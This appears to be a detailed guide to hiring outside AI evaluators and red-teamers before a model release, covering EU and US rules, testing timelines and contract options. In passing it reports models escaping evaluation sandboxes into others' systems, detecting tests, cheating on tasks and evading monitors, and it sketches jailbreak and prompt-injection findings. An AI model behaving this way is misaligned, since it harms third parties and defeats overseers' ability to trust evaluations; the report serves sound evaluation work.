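# Hiring independent AI evaluators and red-teamers at short notice before a model release

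## Who tests AI models before release, and what obliges developers to use them

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer tests what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but since 2022 the leading ones have also brought in outsiders, including nonprofit research groups, security firms, academics and government institutes. These outside testers often start only days or a few weeks before the scheduled release. The law barely regulates how developers and outside testers deal with each other, so much of the value of an outside test depends on a contract they sign in a hurry.

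### From the end of training to release

The main training run produces a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through development. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and engineers add filters around it. Each round of training produces a new checkpoint, and staff run tests throughout. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the developer decides whether to release the model. Developers usually publish a system card with the release, which is their own report on the model's tests and safeguards.

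Outside testing has drawbacks at any point in that cycle. An early checkpoint leaves time to test properly and fix problems, but customers will use a different model. A late checkpoint is close to the product, but a bad finding is hard to act on so near the launch. The developer also has to choose which version to give testers. A helpful-only model, which answers every request, lets them measure capability without interference from refusals, but they need the version with safeguards to test the safeguards themselves.

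Outside testers bring specialist knowledge that the developer may lack, and they think of tests that its own staff would not. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure the results hold outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result.

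### Evaluators, red-teamers and auditors

People use these three words loosely, but they describe different jobs.

Evaluators measure what a model can do. Before OpenAI publicly released its Astra model, SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biology, tested what the model could do in that field. Such work depends on test suites that exist before the model arrives, and a rough estimate from 2024 put the labour behind a serious suite at around 10,000 hours.

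A red-teamer attacks a model to find holes in its safeguards. For example, a chemist might spend two days trying to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, recording every phrasing that works. One success proves that there is a hole, but two days of failure prove much less, since a more patient attacker might have got through. The same 2024 estimate put the time each outside red-teamer spent on a model at about ten hours. When time is short, a developer can find a few capable red-teamers within days, but nobody can build a good test that fast, so the developer has to hire an evaluator who already has one.

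An auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. For example, if a developer's published safety policy commits it to running a set of cyberattack tests before every release, the auditor examines the records to see whether and when staff ran them and what they did about the results. An auditor could do all of this without entering a single prompt, so hiring an auditor does not necessarily mean that outsiders have tested the model.

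### What every engagement must settle

Whichever job the outsider takes on, the two sides have to agree on four matters.

Access limits everything else an evaluator can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. An evaluator can have plenty of one and too little of another.

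An evaluator's independence depends on who pays for the work, what other ties it has to the developer, and who chooses the method. Confidentiality terms separately determine what the evaluator may disclose publicly. Developers have real reasons for secrecy, since an unreleased model is a trade secret and some findings would help criminals, but findings kept private do little for the public.

Liability is now a practical concern in AI evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* recounts four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other people's systems without authorisation. The parties to a test should decide before it starts who would be liable to the owners of such systems.

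In negotiations with outside evaluators, AI companies "have all the bargaining power", Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR. An evaluator who refuses poor terms may not get access to the model. Kokotajlo proposes a law requiring outside evaluation and specifying how extensive it must be.

### From GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

Outside testing before release took its present shape with GPT-4. By its own count, OpenAI recruited more than fifty outside experts to attack the model, starting in August 2022, and released it in March 2023. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). The team tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at both. But the team could not fine-tune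 the model (train it further) for the task and never had access to the final version. Both limits are still common in outside evaluations.

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would submit their models to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller noted for the Associated Press that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

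Little came of it at first. METR tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but as of spring 2024 the public record showed no special early access for METR after that. Google DeepMind was the main exception. It shared a model with the UK's AI Safety Institute, and it gave several outside groups a number of weeks with a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro, paid them for their time and let them turn the safety filters down or off. Part of the difficulty was practical. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support from its own staff.

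By January 2026, outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities had become part of how developers assess risk before a release, according to Charnock and colleagues, who cited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. But they objected that evaluators could often only send the model queries and read its answers, and commonly had days to work when they needed weeks.

Governments now test models too. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements for early access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CGTN (2026) reported that officials had renegotiated these agreements from Biden-era versions. A presidential order in June set up a wider scheme for government review before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary.

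After a summer of incidents in which models broke into outside systems, developers began letting some evaluators work inside their companies with some of the access staff have. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

### What the EU Code asks for

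Outside testing has become normal but is still mostly optional. As of early December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to have outsiders test a model before release.

The EU comes closest to obliging developers to use independent testers. Article 55 of its AI Act puts binding duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a small number of companies with the most advanced models. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. The code is voluntary, as its chairs say in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute.

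A developer that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) takes on a fairly firm commitment. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to ensure that qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. "Independent external" means that the evaluators have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and are free from its control in reaching conclusions. They need expertise in the risk at hand, experience of testing models, proper information security and, if they will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect those secrets. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission. Appendix 3.5 has no clause on who pays if a test does damage.

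There are two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or through minor gains that add no material risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference in its design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship almost certainly would not.

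The other exception, and the one that matters for rushed engagements, is for a developer that looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The search has to start early. The Code's example is a public call that stays open for 20 business days, so a developer that starts contacting evaluators ten days before launch would have trouble relying on the exception. Even a developer that qualifies must count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

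Under the Code, evaluation teams, including outside ones, must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Because this is only an example, developers can argue for less, and recorded access windows have often been much shorter. A developer that followed this and the earlier 20-day example one after the other would need 40 business days, or eight weeks, before it had a result.

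NPR reports that the EU recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. That is a fair summary for the industry as a whole, but it understates the obligation on companies that have signed the Code, which can leave out outside evaluators only if one of the two exceptions applies.

### What the American state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, each of these larger developers must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The wording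 would allow a developer to report that none were involved.

The law still requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a firm promise of outside testing in that document becomes a legal duty. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A system card that described a two-day look as a thorough independent evaluation could plausibly break this rule. The maximum civil penalty is small for companies of this size. A California Legislature analysis records an amendment that cut it from $10 million to $1 million.

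Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it. A developer who has to arrange a test quickly can therefore hand over a checkpoint without first publishing the report that a release would require.

The governor of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act closely resembles the Californian law. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). A transparency report is due before or at release (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

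Earlier drafts of New York's act required a third-party audit, which the final version omits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In California, a 2025 draft required annual audits starting in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted California law does not require audits.

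Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first of the three state laws to make developers retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audit duty. That is two years before the Californian drafters thought auditors would be ready.

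The audit under the Illinois law takes place once a year, regardless of the release schedule, and checks the developer's compliance. A company could pass it and still release a model that no outsider had tested, if its framework allowed this.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the nearest deadline and the least legal force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It lists four layers of control: internal controls on the model, an internal team to check those controls, an outside check, and a board committee to oversee the rest. For the outside check, according to the clauses reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies are to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator"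 who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirement.

The six companies did not set dates until a meeting on 3 December, when they agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. The White House statement quoted by Reuters describes the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety", which is vaguer than the September text and could describe any of the three jobs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has already said that its four embedded assessors support its commitments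 under the accord. It has good grounds for saying so, because the September text refers to an "auditor or evaluator".

The deadline applies only to hiring. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its commitment by signing a contract on 30 December, then release a new model in the second week of January before the auditor had examined anything.

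## How much time evaluators get, and what is lost when it is short

Evaluators with a signed contract may still get too little time with the model. In cases where developers or evaluators have published dates, outside evaluators in 2025 and 2026 usually had between three working days and three weeks, less than the EU Code's example of 20 business days.

### Notice, access and work

Published figures for evaluators' time measure three different things: notice, access and work. Notice is how long before the release an evaluator hears about the job. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that it is often just 10 to 14 days. Access is how long the evaluator can use the model, and it has to fit within the notice along with the paperwork, preparation and report. Work is the time staff spend testing.

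The length of evaluators' access to a model can differ a lot from the hours they spend testing it. SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, eight days that included only six weekdays. It ran automated tests, and three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours between them questioning the model by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, which is about 12 hours each.

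The table below also draws on METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's collection of quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. Some entries in the collection may be wrong, because miclchen compiled it with Claude and only spot-checked the results.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time on record | What the figure counts | Source |
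|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days (5 agreed) | Access | SecureBio's disclosure, via NPR |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 calendar days | Access | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Unclear | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week | Access | System card, via miclchen |
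| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Unstated; first checkpoint arrived 12 days before launch | Time to launch | System card, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Work | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Work | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Access, then work | System card, via miclchen |
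| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo Research | Under 1 week each | Access | Research paper, via miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Work | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Two red-teaming groups | 2 weeks | Work | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Work | System card and METR's report, via miclchen |
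| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Work | METR's report, via miclchen |
| *Earlier:* o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access | METR's report, via miclchen |
| *Earlier:* o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | Access | METR's report, via miclchen |
| *Earlier:* GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch | Length of the campaign, inferred | System card, via miclchen |
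| *Earlier:* Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Access | Technical report, via miclchen |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini probably describe the same period, since 15 business days is three weeks. METR's three weeks on GPT-5 is among the longest recent entries. Microsoft's red team also spent "several weeks" on GPT-5, but the table omits it because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

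These rows are not reliable evidence of a trend, because many evaluations have no published length, and the evaluators who disclose one may be those with the most to complain about.

### Astra, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

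OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days for its biology tests. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four business days, or six calendar days, according to the disclosure that NPR reported. Outsiders know this because SecureBio has a policy of publishing how long it had access and, when that was too short, the likely effect on its judgment of the risk.

OpenAI's schedule was somewhat flexible. During Astra's development, the company paused internal work that did not meet its new security safeguards until that work complied. Irregular, a security firm that ran three suites of hacking tests, was happier with the arrangements than SecureBio. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it praised the depth of evaluation that OpenAI had made possible. The report gives no dates, so readers can't tell whether Irregular had more time than SecureBio or just needed less.

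Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. It had given Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than those dates suggest. Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop its experiments, and it decided not to provide "any formal assessment" at that stage. Anthropic reported this in the system card.

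Apollo's decision was more useful to readers than a weak assessment would have been. A paragraph reporting no serious problems after a few days of preliminary tests could easily have looked like approval.

METR's work on GPT-5 shows what a longer engagement allows. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI supplied all the key background information METR asked for, and METR could read the model's reasoning in some tests. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at two and a quarter hours, meaning the model had about a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person that long. The margin of error ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours.

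METR also had time to check its own result. An automated monitor checked 789 runs for deliberate underperformance by GPT-5 and found no clear evidence of it. People who read some of the runs noticed that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested, and in one run it identified the exact test. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead researchers about its abilities, or to survive and copy itself outside human control.

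METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation "a big step forward", but the three weeks came late. According to OpenAI's system card, if METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because the dangers in question could arise from the company's internal use of the model or from theft. More time for evaluation just before launch would not have solved that problem.

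### What a short window removes

An evaluator first has to get its tests running on the new model. Question-and-answer tests are fairly quick to set up. Tests of longer tasks need a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps in a row, and a new model may not work well with an existing scaffold. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's interface lacked a setting that METR's scaffold normally used, so each step used more tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then. Developers can reduce this work. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide written for outside assessors.

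An evaluator's first scores may be far too low, because drawing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation, means trying different prompts, tools and scaffolds. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold, but at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The comparison is rough because METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, but an evaluator with time to try only Codex would probably have reported well under half the time horizon that METR found.

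Attacking safeguards also takes time. SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could break GPT-5.5's safeguards, so it said it was uncertain whether they would hold against a highly motivated user. It did not attribute the lack of systematic testing to the eight-day window. But its scientists had found that rewording a request could weaken the model's refusals, and a red-teamer would want another week to investigate this further.

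Evaluators also have to read the runs, because scores can be too low or too high. METR examined failed runs and found seven problematic tasks, and excluding them raised the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3 hours 28 minutes. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the time horizon estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a dangerous task and then supplied part of the answer anyway, which a count of refusals would miss.

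Cheating by a model can greatly change an evaluation's result. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. An evaluator who had not checked for cheating could have published either one with confidence. More time might not have produced a robust figure, however, because METR's tasks do not give reliable results at the top of that range.

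Late changes to the model can also undo finished work. METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went as follows:

- On 4 November 2025, METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November, it received another.
- On 10 November, OpenAI answered the most critical of METR's questions about the model.
- On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the checkpoint of 7 November was final.
- On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
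- On 14 November, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

The evaluation lasted two weeks, but METR collected the main results in its published report after the warning about the bug, which came only two days before the first draft. The review of failed runs used an earlier checkpoint. An evaluator with a single week would have had to publish either doubtful results or almost none.

The chance to influence the release is the last thing lost when evaluation time is short. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing GPT-5 for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. They reported 47 findings. OpenAI identified 10 as notable and changed its safeguards before launch. Two weeks was enough because engineers could patch these faults without retraining the model. A dangerous ability in the model itself would have been much harder to deal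 with in that time.

### Why the time is short

Competition is the most obvious reason evaluators get little time. OpenAI released Astra about ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A 20-business-day evaluation that started only once the model was finished would have taken four of those ten weeks, while rivals kept releasing models. Some executives also want government reviews to be quick. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said they should take "a few days or a few weeks" (carvao, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*).

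Developers also keep improving a model until shortly before launch, so they have no final version to hand over earlier. The late handover is still partly a scheduling choice. If a developer fixes the launch date first, any delay in training cuts into the evaluators' time. The developer could instead wait an agreed number of business days after the final checkpoint before launching.

Evaluators rarely have the bargaining power to insist on that. Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 kept its name off a conclusion it could not support but did not stop the launch. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround", in a system card that miclchen quotes. Kasten expects the shortage of time to get worse.

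### Can later testing make up for it?

Developers can reply that a release is one moment in a longer process. OpenAI argues for sustained relationships with outside assessors who test its models regularly. When it launched Astra, it also began using tools to monitor all outside use of the model for signs of misaligned behaviour, which it said took significant computing power.

Evaluators agree with much of this. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release does not adequately manage the risk. Testing a car or a toy before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it. METR has since run longer assessments inside companies, in February to March and August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.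 A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and METR later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities that a few days of testing one launch model would probably have missed.

Earlier work can also make a short evaluation more reliable. Before METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had judged that models slightly more capable than GPT-5 would pose little risk of the kinds it studied, so it mainly had to check that the new model was only a small improvement. This is a good argument for a short window when a developer releases a modest update.

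Evaluators cannot safely apply old conclusions to a model like Astra, because the jump in capability is too large. On the largest of Irregular's test suites, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, says that substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio received.

Another weakness of testing after release is that people are already using the model. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but this review came out on 12 March 2026, five weeks after the launch. METR (2026) also thought there might be similar behaviours that nobody had detected, and recommended deeper study of the model's ability to recognise tests. Its reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared in October and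 November. By then, METR had published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Monitoring is faster, but it can fail. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these findings came mainly from tests with such instructions. Still, a developer that cuts an evaluation short cannot treat monitoring as a full replacement for it.

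Later testing can be good enough if the developer can still fix the problem after release. If a model on the developer's own servers turns out to be vulnerable to a new kind of prompt injection, engineers can add a filter that afternoon, and most users will never notice. But adding a filter a month later won't change what someone has already learned from the model about making a virus more dangerous. Testing for dangers like this, including those SecureBio had four days to look for in Astra, has to happen before release.

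## Choosing evaluators and getting them under contract in time

A developer with a month until launch should decide, in this order, what it most needs to find out, which kind of test could show that in the time left, who could do the work, and what contract would get them started soonest. If it starts by calling whichever evaluator is free, it will get the tests that evaluator already has, which may have little to do with the danger that should determine whether the model is released.

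### The question behind the release decision

A question is useful only if some answer to it would change the launch. Suppose a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. If the company's own tests put a new model just below that threshold, the launch depends on whether those tests underestimated the model. If they put it well above the threshold, the launch depends on whether the safeguards work, and measuring the model's knowledge of biology again would add little.

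OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends a different set-up for each kind of question. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should give it the best tools and scaffold a capable user would have. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack a realistic attacker could carry out. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all.

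The wrong test set-up can produce misleading results. OpenAI cites a simulated hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator could have compared several models fairly at 10 million tokens and still badly underestimated all of them.

A developer with only a few days is more likely to get a clear answer about one danger than about whether the model is safe in general. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that widening the scope of an evaluation from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the result.

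### Five kinds of engagement

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides outside assessment into independent evaluations, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject experts, and treats red-teaming as separate work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts much the same activities by purpose. Confirmation checks the developer's own work, robustness assessments test the model by different methods, and supplementation provides expertise or staff the developer lacks. Reviews of methods are a form of confirmation, independent evaluations and red-teaming are both robustness assessments, and expert probing is closest to supplementation.

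The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, but that a model near or past one might also need robustness testing.

The table below also includes testing by a government institute. It assumes that the parties already have an agreement. Its starting times are estimates because developers rarely publish them.

| Engagement | What it needs | How soon it can start | What it cannot show |
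|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Finished tests, a checkpoint close to the release version and a large enough computing budget | Days if the tests exist, months if the evaluator has to build them | That the model lacks an ability, if the evaluator had little time to draw it out |
| Review of the developer's methods | Full records of the tests, scoring and reasoning, and reviewers who know both testing and the danger | Days, once the records are in order | Faults that appear only when someone runs the tests |
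| Probing by subject experts | Specialists, a secure interface, a questionnaire and often a helpful-only model | Days with a standing network, weeks without one | How well real novices would do |
| Red-teaming by a firm or paid crowd | The safeguards planned for release, rules on what counts as a failure and a list of known weaknesses | Days | That the safeguards have no holes |
| Testing by a government institute | An institute with the interest and staff to do it, and secure access | Days to weeks, depending on the institute's priorities | Dangers outside the fields it chooses to test |

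One independent evaluator rarely covers every danger. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, hacking, and planning laboratory work. A company with no existing contracts could hardly set up that many tests in a month. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators often find only obvious vulnerabilities even when they have three weeks.

OpenAI chose to have outside assessors review its methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The company had retrained the model itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it in areas such as biology and hacking. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its results and methods with the assessors and collecting their recommendations. It changed the final retraining process in response and published which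 recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

A review like this is most useful early, when the developer can still change its tests. If a reviewer discovered in the last week before launch that a test measured general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, nobody would have time to run a better one. At that stage the developer may get more from what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, in which outsiders check whether the evidence supports the developer's safety conclusion. If it doesn't, the developer can weaken the conclusion or postpone the launch.

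Outsiders can also rerun a few decisive tests, such as those that put a model just below a threshold. To do this, they need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum says are often hard to provide.

A developer starting from nothing can organise expert probing more easily than an independent evaluation, because expert probing doesn't need a finished test suite. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biology scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only model. The panel scored how much the model could help someone like themselves compared with how much it could help a novice. These scores are informed guesses. An expert may not notice where a beginner would get stuck, or may overlook help that only a beginner would need.

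For red-teaming, the developer has a wider choice of people. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists individual experts, academic groups, specialist firms and public contests with prizes. The choice depends on who will use the model. If only a few customers will have it, the Forum recommends concentrating on sophisticated attackers who would put in a lot of effort, which favours a specialist firm. If millions of people will have it, testers should also find out what unskilled users can achieve by persistence, and a paid crowd is good at that. But each extra person with early access could leak the model or a working attack.

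Red-teamers can start quickly only if the developer has prepared. Ahmad and colleagues describe the steps: choosing testers to suit the open questions about the model, deciding which version they will use, giving them an interface and instructions, and turning their findings into tests that staff can run again. OpenAI usually asks red-teamers to record each finding in a set format, with the prompt, the model's answer and a risk rating. Without this format, its staff could spend the last days before launch trying to reproduce vague reports.

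Red-teaming can have immediate benefits. For example, red-teamers found they could get sexual images from OpenAI's DALL-E image generator by asking for innocent things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release.

Government institutes can have expertise that no private evaluator can offer. The Forum notes that outside testing is particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving the American and British institutes early access to o3. The American institute tested o3's abilities in hacking and biology.

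The institutes also attack safeguards. The British institute's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that kept applying the pattern from turn to turn, even after the safeguards blocked a request.

A developer can't hire a government institute as it would hire a firm. The institute decides what to test and how many people to assign, so a developer should treat the institute's work as an addition to a private engagement, especially if it is a small developer whose models no institute has tested before.

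### Finding someone qualified who is free

Few organisations can do this work. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, METR had 20 employees in early 2024 and was then the only safety-testing organisation to have worked with leading AI companies. More such organisations existed by August 2025, but the Frontier Model Forum still found few that could assess models rigorously and securely. It also said that few people combine deep knowledge of a field with skill in drawing out a model's abilities.

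Demand then rose suddenly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* described how Anthropic and OpenAI turned to a few small groups, mostly nonprofits, in the autumn of 2026 to help restore confidence in their safety work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was money, because evaluators need a viable business model. The White House Accord has made the shortage worse for now, since all six signatories have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. A smaller developer looking for an evaluator this month may be competing with all six.

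No official list of approved evaluators settles who is qualified. The EU's Code of Practice suggests that members of an evaluation team can show expertise through, for example, a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and widely used test of the danger in question, or three years of work in the field. But the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June its AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence to require of outside evaluators. Membership in the office's Network of Evaluators is not an accreditation, because people and organisations joined by giving their consent at one of two workshops.

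California may eventually offer buyers more help. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the governor signed laws in September to create a registry of evaluators and set standards for "independent verification organizations". The governor also asked a group of experts to consider what should count as an adequate audit.

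Until such standards exist, the developer has to vet evaluators itself. It should ask whether the evaluator has already run its tests on a comparable model and how long the set-up took. It should also ask for the names of the people who will do the work and confirm that they are free on the planned dates, because a small organisation's reputation may rest on two or three specialists, who may be busy with a rival's launch. The evaluator also needs good security, particularly if it will handle a helpful-only model.

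Speed should not be the main reason for choosing an evaluator. Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market of AI auditors will always put speed and cost ahead of safety. He compares it to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that could not get a top rating from one agency took its business to a more compliant one. Evaluators also sign contracts with the companies they test. A developer that hires the only one of five evaluators to promise a full assessment in four days may have picked the least careful.

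### Five contract routes

A one-off services agreement covers a single job and makes sense when the two sides are working together for the first time. They have to agree on confidentiality, publication, payment and liability from scratch, usually with the launch date already fixed. The evaluator may therefore have to choose between accepting the developer's standard terms and losing testing days to negotiation.

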